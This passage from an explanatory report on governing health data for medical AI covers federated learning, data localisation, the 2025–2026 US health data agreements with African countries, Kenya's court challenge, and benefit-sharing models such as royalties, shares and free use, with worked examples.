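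In a data trust, trustees hold the rights over the data and have a legal duty to use them for the benefit of other people, such as the patients. A hospital manager may be tempted to accept a company's fee to pay for a new boiler, but a trustee is supposed to consider only the beneficiaries' interests. Trustees still have to choose how to give the company access, and might let it into a secure environment but refuse to send it files. They have a reason to approve every request if the company's fees pay their salaries, and they may not stand up to the ministry if it appoints them. Many countries' legal systems have no trusts, so hospitals there would need a foundation or a contract that does the same job.

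### Training a model without moving the records

Federated learning sends the model to the hospitals so that the images can stay where they are.

1. The company sends all three the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own images, using its own computer.
3. Each hospital sends back the model's adjusted numbers and no images.
4. The company's server averages the three sets of numbers, giving more weight to hospitals with more images.
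5. The server sends the average back to the hospitals, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times.

For example, say one number in the model starts at 0.50, and the three hospitals adjust it to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.50. They hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the images, so the new value is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.52. This method also needs less bandwidth than sending images. A model of 8 million numbers takes up about 32 megabytes, so each hospital uploads about 3.2 gigabytes over 100 rounds, whereas the smallest hospital's images would take up 400 gigabytes.

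The adjusted numbers can still reveal images. In the simplest kind of model, each unit in the first layer multiplies the brightness of every pixel by a weight and adds a constant. After training on one image, the constant changes by −*ηe*, where *e* measures the unit's error and *η* is the size of the training step. The weight for a pixel of brightness *x* changes by −*ηex*. Anyone who sees both changes can divide the weight's change by the constant's change to get *x*. If the constant changes by −0.020 and the weight by −0.014, the pixel's brightness was 0.7. Repeating this for every pixel rebuilds the X-ray.

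When the hospital trains on many images at once, the same division gives only a blend of them. Models that read X-rays also usually begin with a more complicated layer. Both make the attack much harder, but researchers have recovered recognisable images from updates based on just a few images. The danger is greatest for a clinic with few patients.

Hospitals can hide their individual updates by adding random numbers that cancel out. If one hospital adds 7 to its figure and another subtracts 7, the server gets the right total without receiving either original figure. But the server also cannot identify which hospital has sent faulty updates. Another defence, differential privacy, limits how much any one image can affect the model and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, and accuracy tends to fall most for patients with rare conditions.

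Neither method stops the company from getting the finished model it wants. Federated learning protects the images but does not determine who owns the tool. It does improve the hospitals' bargaining position, because the company needs their cooperation in every training round and they can stop halfway, though the model keeps what it has already learned. Hospitals without a suitable computer cannot take part, so their patients will be missing from the training data unless the company pays for the equipment.

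### Why the location of the servers is not enough

Countries, like Indigenous peoples, can claim data sovereignty, which is authority over how others use their members' data. Data localisation is only a rule that the data must stay on servers inside the country, and a country can have either one without the other.

Kenya's localisation rule, in its Digital Health Act of 2023, requires health data to stay in the country, with narrow exceptions such as for health tourism (Munga and Mosero, 2026, *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test*). But if a hospital keeps every X-ray on a server in Nairobi and gives a foreign company a password, the company's staff can view the X-rays and perhaps download them. Some laws treat remote access as a transfer abroad, and a localisation rule without that provision protects little. Conversely, a ministry could store records with a foreign cloud company and keep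 much of its control by holding the only encryption keys.

Localisation has the clear advantage of keeping servers within reach of a country's courts and regulators. But a poorly defended local server may put patients at more risk than a well-run foreign one, and doctors who study a rare disease may need to pool cases from several countries, which localisation can make harder. Localisation also does not stop a domestic company from exploiting patients' data.

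### The US health agreements

Governments have recently argued in public about who controls health data under aid agreements, which fund disease programmes and are not AI contracts. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had paid for much of the HIV, tuberculosis and malaria care in poorer countries. The State Department has since negotiated new aid agreements with individual countries. *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026), a list kept by the American consumer-rights group Public Citizen, shows 36 countries that signed between 4 December 2025 and 8 October 2026.

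The US also asked countries to sign separate agreements on data and on specimens, such as samples from patients in an outbreak. The State Department has posted some of the specimen agreements but none of the data agreements. Kenya's government published its data agreement after public pressure, and the journalist Emily Bass published the US template.

According to Bass's *US Demands Log-In Credentials for Other Countries' Health Data Systems*, the template agreement lets the US require log-ins to seven kinds of system that it has supported, including electronic medical records. The agreement runs for 25 years under US law alone, and US access continues for ten years after a country ends it. Bass strongly criticizes the template but accepts that a donor may ask for routine reports and check that they are accurate, so the dispute is over whether checking requires a log-in.

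In the U.S. Senate's *Letter to Secretary Rubio on Health Data Sharing Agreements with African Countries* (2026), senators worry that demanding access to other countries' systems could set a precedent that harms Americans. Bass notes that equal terms would give the other country log-ins to the hospital system for US veterans. The US government seems very unlikely to agree to that.

### Eight clauses to negotiate

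A data transfer agreement is a contract that sets what a recipient may do with data, for how long and on what terms. The Kenyan and Nigerian texts show how much its wording matters.

The first clause sets the purposes for which the data may be used. Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2026) report in *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* that Kenya's data agreement allows the US to use the data only for the activities and measures in the aid agreement. They object that these include surveillance, analytics, reporting and emergency response, a range so wide that Kenya could hardly check whether a particular use was permitted. Nigeria's *Specimen Sharing Agreement* (U.S. Department of State, 2025) allows "legitimate public health purposes, including" responding to outbreaks and developing diagnostics, and the word "including" leaves the list open. The X-ray contract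 should say that the company may train and test software that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and that any other use needs new written permission.

Data agreements need a clause on AI training. Nigeria's specimen agreement does not mention AI, and the legal scholar Shirley Genga criticises Kenya's data agreement for the same omission in JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US*. Munga and Mosero warn that Kenyan data could end up in the large collections that companies use to train AI, because the main aid agreement neither allows nor forbids such reuse. The separate data agreement is stricter. Its purpose clause would probably rule out a commercial X-ray reader, but a model that forecasts outbreaks might still count as analytics and so be allowed.

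Nigeria's wording leaves more room for AI uses. Software that recognises a new lung infection on a scan is arguably a diagnostic, and scans taken from patients in an outbreak could be "associated data". The US could then pass them to an American developer. Ordinary tuberculosis X-rays are probably outside the agreement, which covers "novel and emerging" diseases. When a contract does not mention AI, whoever holds the data gets to interpret the terms first. The X-ray contract should specify which model the company may train, and whether it may use the images or the finished tool's outputs to train other models.

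Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) found that a leaked template lets the US pass specimens and data to as many as ten American organisations outside the government. Nigeria's signed text does not limit the number. The US must give written notice when it shares a specimen, but the text does not clearly require notice when it shares data alone, and Nigeria cannot veto a recipient. Nigeria's main aid agreement provides for a committee to approve specimens case by case, but the committee would have to work fast, because Nigeria must start sending material within five days of a request unless the two sides agree on another timetable.

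KELIN, a Kenyan legal group that works on health rights, employs two of the three writers of the article by Maleche and colleagues. In KELIN's *Joint CSO Advocacy on Kenya USA Health Framework* (2025), the group and other organisations also asked whether Kenya would combine patients' records into totals before sending them or the US would do it after they arrived. If the US did it, it would receive individual records despite the promise to share only totals. A hospital can avoid this problem by de-identifying the data itself, as the Hanoi hospitals did.

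Public Citizen's *“America First” Global Health Agreements*, which compares nine signed agreements with the template, found that most countries with available figures had negotiated data agreements shorter than the template's 25 years, and all had negotiated shorter specimen agreements. Kenya's data agreement lasts seven years and Nigeria's specimen agreement five, renewable by mutual consent. Rwanda's data arrangement still lasts 25 years, according to Human Rights Watch. The right to leave early matters as much as the duration. Nigeria cannot end its specimen agreement while the aid agreement is in force, and must give a year's notice after that. A hospital's contract with the company should let the hospital leave at any time for a serious breach.

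The agreement should name the owner of the model separately from the owner of the data. Kenya keeps sole ownership of its data and of the intellectual property in the systems covered, but it is unclear whether this includes a model trained on the data. Maleche and colleagues call the result ownership without control. In the X-ray project, the company might own the model, share ownership with the hospitals, or own it on condition that the hospitals can use it permanently. The same contract should cover payment and access in separate clauses.

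The US agreements are strict about auditing the countries that receive aid. Six of the seven that Human Rights Watch examined give the US access to up to 5% of health facilities, which it selects at random, and Mozambique's sets the limit at 4%. One purpose is to check that US money does not pay for abortions, and these checks may lead patients to avoid clinics. Kenya gained the right to approve any external auditors in writing, according to People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7-year data sharing agreement* (2025). But critics quoted in Obadha's *US-Kenya health deal* (2025) say Kenya has no way to audit what the US does with the data. The hospitals in the X-ray project should be able to send an independent auditor to inspect the company's access logs and training records each year, at the company's expense.

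Deletion is harder to secure. Under Kenya's agreement, the US must store and dispose of the data according to both Kenyan rules and American standards for federal records. These could conflict, because federal rules often require agencies to keep records. Under Nigeria's agreement, the US may keep using all the data it has already received even if Nigeria terminates the agreement. Deleting files does not change a model already trained on them, so the X-ray contract should also specify whether the company must retrain the tool or stop selling it, and which breaches would require this.

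The last clause decides whose law applies and who settles disputes. Kenya's data agreement is much better than the template here because it gives Kenyan law priority in any conflict. Local law offers less protection in Liberia and Mozambique, which have no comprehensive data protection law. Critics quoted by Obadha point to a paragraph under which Kenya's agreement creates no legal rights or obligations. If that paragraph holds, the priority of Kenyan law matters little because nobody could sue. The Nigerian text leaves disputes to consultation between the governments and preserves their immunity from lawsuits.

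A company has no such immunity, so the hospitals can demand more than Kenya or Nigeria got. They can require disputes to go to local courts, or to arbitration, whose decisions most countries enforce. They can also ask the company to deposit money in advance, so they don't have to collect it abroad after a breach.

### How the two governments defended the deal

American and Kenyan officials said that critics had misread the Kenyan deal. Mignon Houston, a State Department spokesperson, said that the data belonged to the Kenyan government and that Kenyan privacy law protected it, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025). Kenya's president and health minister said that the US would receive only combined figures that identified nobody. Ouma Oluga, a senior health official, told The Standard that Kenya's data protection regulator had cleared the deal before it was signed (*Kenya to share only aggregate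 health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal*). Oluga also said that the US needed the figures to run the programmes it supports and to account for taxpayers' money. Medical Brief reports a similar reason in the template, accountability to Congress.

Kenya also did not agree to everything the US wanted. Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* reports that the government said it had signed no specimen agreement. The government would share outbreak data on request if regulators agreed and the data came from work the US supported.

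The signed text supports much of this defence, including the claims about ownership and Kenyan law. But African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026) quotes a promise to withhold individual records only "to the maximum extent practical", and Kenya also agreed to provide log-ins where appropriate. Combined figures can also identify people, for example if a table shows a single infant with HIV at a village clinic. The defence is weakest on enforcement because Kenya would have had to trust the US to follow the rules.

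### What refusing cost

Ghana withdrew from its negotiations over sharing data and specimens, according to the Center for Global Development, an American research institute. The US template shows what Ghana was probably asked for, but Public Citizen's collection of drafts does not include Ghana's.

Zimbabwe refused in February 2026, partly over the same demands. *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal* (Zimba, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a government spokesman objecting that Zimbabwe would supply "the raw materials for scientific discovery" with no assurance of getting the products. In September the US announced that it had ended all health assistance to Zimbabwe.

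The US asked Zambia for more than data. The leaked draft made the whole health agreement depend on a second deal, which reportedly required changes to how Zambia governs its minerals. Zambian negotiators also questioned why they should share data for up to 25 years in return for five years of aid. A leaked American memo said the US needed to threaten to withdraw aid, or actually withdraw it, to make progress. Zambia held out for months and signed a revised agreement on 8 October. Its health minister, Roma Chilengi, said the new text had no conditions on specimens and no longer included the clauses on sharing individual health data. Chilengi put the American contribution at $1.5 billion over five years.

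Zambia and Zimbabwe objected to similar clauses. Zambia got better terms, while Zimbabwe lost its aid. Zambia may have gained by continuing to negotiate, or because the US wanted its minerals. Either way, the template was negotiable. Munga and Mosero note that the US, in its press release on Senegal's agreement, promised that it would get no access to private patient data. Still, a ministry that might lose its patients' HIV drugs is in a poor position to refuse, which casts doubt on whether those who agreed could have said no. A hospital negotiating with an X-ray company is usually freer to refuse, as long as its patients' treatment does not depend on the deal.

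### Kenya's courts

Senator Okiya Omtatah and the Consumer Federation of Kenya went to court within days of the deal's signing on 4 December 2025. They complained that the government had consulted neither the public nor Parliament, and that patients' data were at risk. Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026) reports the federation's argument that once the data were abroad, Kenyan courts could not recall them or oversee their use. The High Court suspended the data-sharing provisions on 11 December and the whole deal on 19 December. In January the attorney general asked the Court of Appeal to lift the orders. Planning for the programmes continued during the case, according to the Center for Global Development.

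On 8 December 2026 Judge Patricia Nyaundi declared both the aid agreement and the data agreement void with immediate effect. KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026) attributes the ruling to a breach of Article 10 of the constitution, which covers public participation, transparency and accountability. The judge called the deal binding and held that the government could not commit Kenyans to it without meaningful public participation. The judge also refused the attorney general and the data protection regulator's request for a 30-day delay.

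Early reports differ on whether the court found the data sharing unlawful. KELIN and Xinhua describe a ruling about how the government made the agreements. allAfrica's *Kenyan Court Voids $2.45 Billion U.S. Health Deal* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that the court also found that the provisions on sharing medical data breached the constitution. If only the process was at fault, the government could consult the public and sign much the same text again, but if the provisions were too, the two countries would have to rewrite them. KELIN published its account before the court had released the written judgment.

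The judgment protects Kenyans' right to a say, but it puts at risk $1.6 billion in American funding for HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and other programmes. A court may likewise cancel the hypothetical X-ray contract after the health ministry has signed it and the company has spent years on the tool. The company should ask what consultation the country's law requires, and the ministry should publish the draft while people can still change it.

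### The African Union's framework

African governments are trying to agree on common rules so that each country does not have to negotiate alone. On 22 October, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) announced in a press release that the African Union's member states had validated a continental framework for governing health data (allAfrica, *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework*, 2026). The framework is meant to guide national laws and set shared safeguards for privacy and security. It proposes a "federated approach", in which countries share information across borders while each oversees its own data system. This approach does not have to involve federated learning.

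The framework has been validated but not yet adopted. Africa CDC still has to make the agreed amendments and take it through the African Union's policy processes, where it should be considered in 2027. Member states would then have to put it into practice, with technical help from Africa CDC and the organisation Transform Health.

The framework puts governments in charge of health data, which Africa CDC's director-general, Jean Kaseya, describes as the start of health sovereignty. Common rules would make it harder for a donor or company to play one country off against another. They would not protect patients whose own government agrees to bad terms. The Kenyan petitioners, for example, were suing their own government. Until countries write the framework into law, the hospitals in the X-ray project would have to rely on existing national law and their own contract.

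## Agreeing what is given back

A hospital can keep its images on its own servers, under its own country's law, and still get nothing for letting a company learn from them. Benefit sharing means returning part of what a project yields, in money, access, skills or infrastructure, to those whose data or work made it possible. Annotators and researchers can claim pay and credit for their work, and patients and hospitals can claim a return for the data itself.

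| Form of return | Who usually receives it | When it arrives | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront payment | The hospital or ministry | On signing | The price is too low because nobody has valued the data |
| Royalty, a share of sales | The hospital, the ministry or a community fund | Each year the product sells | The product never sells, or the contract defines sales narrowly |
| Equity, meaning shares in the company | The hospital or a community fund | When the holder sells the shares | The company collapses first |
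| Free or cheap use of the tool | Clinics and their patients | After the tool reaches the market | Clinics lack the machines or staff to use it |
| Access fees | The health system, or the office that runs its data service | With each request for data | Fees cover only costs, or keep out researchers with small grants |
| Training | Hospital staff and students | During the project | Trained people leave for better pay |
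| Equipment | The hospital | During the project | Nobody pays for repairs |
| Results | Patients and their communities | When the findings are reliable | Nobody can trace the patients |

Results can matter more to a patient than money. If the finished tool finds signs of tuberculosis in an old X-ray that a doctor had read as normal, the patient may still be ill and infectious. If this happened once in every 1,000 images, 200 people in the invented project would need a phone call. The hospitals could call them only if they had kept the key linking coded images to names. Some of the 200 will have died, recovered or never had the disease, so it makes sense to start with the newest X-rays. The contract should cover the calls and follow-up tests whether or not the tool sells.

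### Comparing three offers

Suppose the company offers the hospitals a choice of $100,000 on signing, a royalty of 1% of sales, or free use of the tool for 300,000 screenings a year that would otherwise cost $1 each. The tool has a one-in-five chance of reaching the market, and if it does, the company expects sales of $20 million a year for five years. These figures are invented.

The expected value of an offer is what it would pay if the tool succeeded, multiplied by the chance of success. The upfront sum doesn't depend on success.

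| Offer | Value over five years if the tool sells | Expected value at a 20% chance | Chance at which it equals the upfront sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront payment | $100,000 | $100,000 | Not applicable |
| 1% royalty | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | 10% |
| Free use | $1,500,000 | $300,000 | About 7% |

The upfront sum is therefore worth more than the royalty if the chance of success is below 10%, and more than free use if it is below about 7%. The company knows the chance better than the hospitals do. If it privately puts the chance at 5%, it expects the royalty to cost $50,000, half as much as the upfront payment, so it has a reason to recommend the royalty. The hospitals should ask for the company's own forecast and its record with earlier products.

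Expected values also don't show the hospitals' risk of getting nothing, which is four in five with either the royalty or free use. A company developing ten products can absorb eight failures, but a hospital with one archive can't spread its risk that way. If finding, de-identifying and copying the images costs the hospitals $100,000, as in the earlier pricing example, the upfront offer only covers their costs, and the other two would probably leave them with a loss. The company should pay these costs separately, before anyone discusses a return.

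If the tool takes three years to reach the market and the hospitals discount future money by 10% a year, the royalty's expected value falls to about $114,000 and that of free use to about $171,000. The royalty is then worth more than the upfront sum only if the chance of success is above roughly 18%, and free use only if it is above roughly 12%.

Free use is worth $1 a screening only if the hospitals would have paid that price. If a rival sells a similar tool for 20 cents, the expected value drops from $300,000 to $60,000. A ministry also has to budget for follow-up laboratory tests. At the low cut-off in the earlier screening example, the tool flags about 21% of the people screened, or 62,250 of 300,000 a year. At $10 a test, testing them would cost more than $620,000 a year, about twice the $300,000 value of the free screenings. The tests would find thousands of real cases, so this may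 be money well spent.

Still, free use has a big advantage in a negotiation because it costs the company little. If each extra screening costs 5 cents to run, the company spends $15,000 a year to provide something worth up to $300,000 a year to the hospitals. It also loses whatever the hospitals would have paid, but that may be nothing if they couldn't have afforded the tool. A sensible opening request would be reimbursement of the hospitals' costs, a modest upfront payment, free use and a royalty on sales in rich countries.

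It is harder to say how large the royalty should be. Kakraba and colleagues ask whether data that improve a foreign model's performance by 20% should earn 20% of the revenue, the computing power or the intellectual property. No formula converts a performance gain into a fair share, since a small gain in accuracy might determine whether regulators approve a tool and a large one might not increase sales.

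A better starting point is to ask how much each source of data adds to sales. Suppose the tool would bring in $20 million a year if trained on both the hospitals' images and the company's existing data, $10 million on the company's data alone, and $4 million on the hospitals' images alone. The hospitals' images add $10 million if counted after the company's data and $4 million if counted first. The average, $7 million, is called the Shapley value and is 35% of the total. Engineers, clinical trials and sales staff also contributed to those sales, so the hospitals can't claim all $7 million. But if both sides agree to set aside a tenth of sales for all the data, the hospitals would receive 35% of $2 million, or $700,000 a year, which is a 3.5% royalty. The inputs are guesses, but arguing about them is more productive than arguing about an unexplained percentage.

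### Hospitals that took shares

The best-documented gamble on equity in this field involved Sensyne Health, a British company founded in 2018 that used AI to analyse patients' records for drug companies. It signed agreements with NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals in England, and paid them partly in its own shares. The company was worth £225 million when it joined the stock exchange that year, according to City A.M.'s *Peer-backed technology firm Sensyne Health plots FTSE departure as financial issues escalate*.

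The Royal Wolverhampton trust's agreement with Sensyne covered 700,000 patients' records. According to LaingBuisson News' *Sensyne signs SRA with Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust*, the trust got 0.9% of the company, royalties on revenue from the research, and up to £250,000 a year for five years to spend on research computing. The computing money came to at most £1.79 per patient over the five years.

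Cambridge University Hospitals signed its agreement with Arcturis in December 2021. *Our agreement with Arcturis* explains that the trust received 4,285,714 shares, a royalty and up to £350,000 a year for computing, and promised not to sell the shares for two years. The trust's announcement, *Ethical application of AI aims to improve patient care and treatment*, put its stake at 2.6% and the combined stake of all the NHS trusts at 16.2%.

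Within weeks, Sensyne's board warned that the company might not last beyond early February. By April it held the records of 12.9 million UK patients, according to Digital Health, and needed a rescue. Lenders offered up to £15 million on terms that would leave existing shareholders with almost nothing. Bloomberg's *U.K. Labour Peer’s Data Firm Drops 89% on Shareholder Wipeout* (2022) reported an 89% fall in the share price. The shares left the stock exchange in May, when Cambridge's promise not to sell its shares still had about a year and a half left.

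Other trusts lost more because they had joined earlier. Oxford University Hospitals recorded a loss of £9.16 million. Chelsea and Westminster lost about $6.5 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *2 UK hospitals lost nearly $18M when AI startup collapsed*, and Fudzilla reported that the trust's remaining stake was worth £387,000. These are losses on paper, since the trusts got their stakes in exchange for access to data, but they had also given up the chance to ask for cash instead.

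The campaign group medConfidential wrote to the trusts that April, urging them to end their agreements and have the data returned or deleted. medConfidential (2022) argued that the contracts allowed this when control of the company changed, and that patients would otherwise become "guinea-pigs" for business plans nobody had yet defined. It also disputed the claim that the records were anonymous. Several trusts reviewed their agreements, according to HSJ's *Trusts left with valueless company shares given in exchange for patient data*. Cambridge kept its agreement with the company, which renamed itself Arcturis, and approves each request for data separately, leaving out patients who have used the national opt-out.

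Arcturis has continued to recruit hospitals. When the Royal Berkshire trust joined in November 2025, the benefit Arcturis (2025) announced was a two-year fellowship for a data engineer at the trust. Arcturis did not mention shares.

Shares also create a conflict of interest, because a hospital that owns part of a company gains when it approves the company's next request for data or buys its product instead of a rival's. If a hospital accepts shares, people with no stake in their value should make those decisions. The hospital should also be free to sell the shares from the start, and should treat them as a bonus on top of a payment that is acceptable without them. A royalty on one product is also risky, but it can continue after the company is sold if the contract binds the buyer.

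### Free software from Google DeepMind

In 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust in London, gave Google's AI company DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that alerted clinicians to sudden kidney damage. Under a later contract, the trust received free use of Streams for five years. In July 2017 the UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, found that the trust had broken data protection law in the way it supplied the records, partly because patients would not have expected this use.

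Through the deal, the trust got a working app called Streams, which detected kidney damage with a standard NHS formula. DeepMind did not train AI on these records. But Google announced in 2021 that it would shut Streams down, so the trust had to do without it or find a replacement. An agreement that promises free use should also set a date before which the company can't withdraw the product, and provide a copy of the software that someone else could run afterwards.

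DeepMind's agreement with Moorfields Eye Hospital is closer to the X-ray project, because DeepMind trained a model on the hospital's eye scans. If the resulting tool passed clinical trials, Moorfields could use it free at its 30 UK sites for an initial five years. DeepMind also cleaned and labelled the scans, and Moorfields kept the improved dataset for other research. This benefit didn't depend on a product reaching the market. The hospitals in the X-ray project could also ask to keep the labelled data, since 200,000 labelled images would help a national university train its own model.

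### Sharing revenue with communities

People who give samples usually receive nothing in return unless someone has promised them a share. A member of the Karitiana people in Brazil told *The New York Times* in 2007 that scientists had lied to them. Their blood and DNA later sold for $85 a sample, and they received none of the money. In Samoa, American researchers tried to patent a test for obesity risk without naming their Samoan colleagues as inventors. The researchers later abandoned the application and said they had always intended to share the benefits. Medical Brief's *US drug company shares profits with indigenous gene-donors*, which summarises a later *New York Times* report, describes both cases as background to its account of a company that tried to do better.

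That company is Variant Bio, based in Seattle, which looks for drug targets in the genes of populations that other researchers have neglected. It now calls itself an AI drug discovery company, and in September it announced that it was extending its research with the drug maker Boehringer Ingelheim to heart disease (Variant Bio, 2026). Its published terms are unusually detailed. Under its *Benefit-Sharing Pledge* (2024), Variant Bio gives 10% of each study's budget, up to $100,000, to local non-profit organisations once it has all the samples. It then donates 4% of its net revenue each year. If another company buys it or it joins the stock exchange, it makes a final payment based on 4% of its shares.

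In New Zealand, Variant Bio spent $100,000 on local health organisations, scholarships and conferences for Indigenous people. It also reported its findings to communities. In French Polynesia, its research found that local people did not have the raised risk of a fatal reaction to a gout drug seen in some Asian populations, which encouraged wider use of the drug. A $50 million deal with the drug maker Novo Nordisk then triggered the longer-term payments, as Fierce Biotech's *Novo Nordisk and Variant set out to find new metabolic treatments* reported. If all $50 million counted as net revenue, 4% would be $2 million, or about $222,000 for each of the nine countries or territories where Variant Bio had partner communities.

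Much of the deal money may not count towards the pledge, which excludes money that pays for research, as well as a reserve for future costs. If $30 million of the deal paid for research, the communities' share would fall from $2 million to $800,000. Variant Bio's promise to seek affordable prices for the communities also doesn't cover a medicine that a drug company develops in its own programme with Variant Bio's help. If the meaning of the pledge is unclear, Variant Bio decides it in good faith, either alone or with its board or a benefit-sharing committee.

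Under these terms, a population keeps its share only while at least 80% of its samples remain "active". A sample stops being active if the donor's consent no longer covers its use or if its genetic sequence becomes public. So if more than a fifth of the donors withdrew, everyone in that population would lose the revenue share, including those who stayed. That gives people a reason to press their neighbours not to withdraw. A community that published its own sequences to help other scientists could also lose its share. The company has a reason for the rule, since public data are worth less to it, but it could reduce payments in proportion to the samples lost instead of ending them.

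The end date is another weakness. If the company is sold before its first drug reaches patients, communities get their share of the sale price but nothing from later sales of the drug. Investors with a prior claim are paid first, so a low sale price might leave the communities with nothing. Even so, 4% is similar to what universities receive when they license their patents, and these communities have a written claim, which hardly any hospital archive has secured for its patients.

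Training and laboratories can outlast a company. H3Africa, a programme of genetic research led by African scientists and funded mainly by the US National Institutes of Health and the British charity Wellcome, gave back mostly in these forms. Its ethics guidance favours benefits such as skills, equipment and better local health services over payments to individual donors. Kakraba and colleagues describe its sample stores in west, east and southern Africa, and its committees of African scientists who decide on access. Researchers there can use these stores for their own studies. But donors in a village may never notice a benefit such as a new freezer in the capital, and institutions need money to keep running after a grant ends.

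People who were promised nothing may have to go to court to get a share of the profits. Doctors took cells from Henrietta Lacks in 1951 without asking her, and companies have long sold products based on them. Her estate sued one of these companies, Thermo Fisher Scientific, in 2021, arguing that it had no right to keep its profits from the cells because it knew how they had been obtained. The two sides settled in August 2023 on confidential terms. The estate went on to sue other companies, including Ultragenyx, Novartis and Viatris.

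The Thermo Fisher settlement shows that a company may pay to end such a claim seven decades later. It sets no legal precedent, and hospitals cannot use its terms to set a price because they are secret. A similar claim over X-rays would also be hard to make, because Lacks's cells came from one identifiable woman and every product made from them descends from her tumour, whereas no part of a trained model belongs to one patient.

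### Fees under the European Health Data Space

European lawmakers chose to charge fees for access to health data rather than require a share of the profits. When the secondary-use rules of the European Health Data Space take effect, companies and researchers will apply to a national office for access. The office may charge for handling the request, and part of the fee may compensate the hospital for preparing the data. Fees must be proportionate to costs, and countries may reduce them for public bodies, universities and small companies. In return for access, users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing their work.

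Suppose preparing the 200,000 X-rays costs a European hospital $100,000. A cost-based fee would cover this whether the company's tool earned nothing or $100 million. Hospitals would avoid the kind of loss seen with Sensyne but would never share in a success. Publication gives the public something back, but a company can publish how well its tool performs and still charge whatever it likes.

The experts interviewed by Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues anticipated this problem. Some feared that drug companies would gain more than the public, and many regretted that the law doesn't require users to make the products of their research openly available. One, who might work for a data access office, hoped it would do more than serve rich companies. Governments could still recover some of the value in other ways, such as taxing company profits or negotiating prices when they buy the finished tools.

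### Treaties on genes and germs

The Nagoya Protocol, an international treaty adopted in 2010, covers the sharing of benefits from genetic resources such as plants and microbes. A company that wants to study a medicinal plant in a country that applies the treaty may need the government's permission, and must agree on how to share any benefits before the research begins. Settling terms in advance is also good advice for hospitals that share patient data. But the treaty excludes human genetic information, as Medical Brief notes, and it wouldn't cover chest X-rays either.

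Scientists can now download a plant's genetic sequence without touching the plant, and it is difficult to tell which of thousands of sequences led to a product. In response, governments meeting in Cali, Colombia, in 2024 agreed on the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025. Large companies that profit from such sequences should contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, and at least half the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities. The companies expected to contribute include some that provide AI services based on genetic sequences, but the scheme does not cover human sequences.

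The fund avoids the hardest part of a royalty, tracing a product to its sources. The same approach would suit AI models trained on scans from fifty countries. But payment is voluntary and the rate is low. At 0.1% of revenue, the maker of the tuberculosis tool would pay $20,000 a year, a tenth of the 1% royalty, and smaller companies needn't pay.

Countries are still negotiating a third model at the World Health Organization (WHO). Kakraba and colleagues describe how laboratories quickly sequenced samples from West African patients during the Ebola outbreak, which helped scientists develop vaccines, while African institutions owned little of what followed. In May 2025 WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement intended partly to prevent this. Countries would share samples and sequences of dangerous germs. In a pandemic, manufacturers that joined the system would make 20% of their vaccines, tests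 and treatments available to WHO, donating at least half of this and selling the rest at affordable prices.

Members left the rules of this exchange to an annex, which they have not yet agreed. Patnaik (2026), in *A Closer Look*, reported informal talks in Geneva in the first week of December and collected the clauses on specimens from the US agreements with Nigeria and Zambia. A country that has already promised its samples in a separate deal has less to offer in exchange for vaccines.

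None of these schemes covers the scans, notes and recordings that train most medical AI. The WHO system might apply to a company that uses virus sequences to design vaccines with AI, depending on the final text. In the X-ray project, any right to benefits must come from the hospitals' contract or their national law.

### Objections to asking for a return

An individual record is worth almost nothing, which is a good argument against paying patients individually for old records. In the invented project, the $100,000 payment comes to 50 cents an image. Even the full $1 million in royalties, if the tool succeeded, would come to $5 an image, and finding each patient to hand it over would cost more than that. But the archive as a whole has value, so the money can go to something the patients share, such as their clinics.

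Patients' collective power is also easier to see than the price of one record. In May 2021, England's health data agency announced that it would collect family doctors' records on a new system unless patients opted out. More than a million people opted out within a month, and the agency put the plan on hold. Redhead, Bowden and colleagues (2024) studied why in *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*. They surveyed 184 patients and 86 family doctors, conducted 18 interviews, and held two focus groups with 22 people.

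The focus groups spoke only negatively about companies' profits, and some people did not want any private company to have their data. Others set a condition, such as the interviewee who said that if drug companies were "making loads" from the data, the NHS should get its share. The focus group members were recruited through a patients' association newsletter, and at least ten of the 22 had some professional or voluntary link to health care, so they may have held stronger views than most patients.

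For *Contribution and legacy*, Groenewald, Appleton and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 health service users in New Zealand, whose average age was 74. Most were happy for researchers to use their de-identified records, often because they wanted to help other people or repay the hospital that had treated them. They disagreed about companies using the records. Some distrusted anyone who would use the data to make money, while others thought profit was normal and that companies had the resources to develop new drugs. One suggested that a company using the hospital's data should give the hospital a discount or treat a certain number of patients free each year. Another wanted New Zealand to get something back from research done overseas.

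These suggestions closely resemble the offer of free screenings. But they come from a narrow group, in which 25 of the 28 people were of European descent, only one was Māori, and everyone had to be comfortable with an online interview in English. Groenewald and colleagues also acknowledge that their scenario may have overstated the benefits of sharing data and understated the risks. Neither study asked people to choose between specific returns, such as cash for the hospital or a cheaper product, so there is little evidence of which they would prefer.

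If people share their records out of generosity, payment might weaken that motive. The social policy scholar Richard Titmuss made this argument about blood donation in 1970. The economists Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson later tested it in Sweden by inviting people to take the health check for becoming a blood donor. Among women, 52% agreed when there was no payment, 30% when they were offered about $7, and 53% when they could choose to give the $7 to charity. Payment made no significant difference among men.

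The experiment was small and concerned blood, but its result fits what patients in both countries said. A personal payment can make a gift feel like a sale, while a payment to the hospital or a charity adds to the good the gift does. Giving nothing back wouldn't protect patients' generosity either, if they later learned a company had made a fortune from records they shared to help others. These points don't justify withholding wages from people who give their time.

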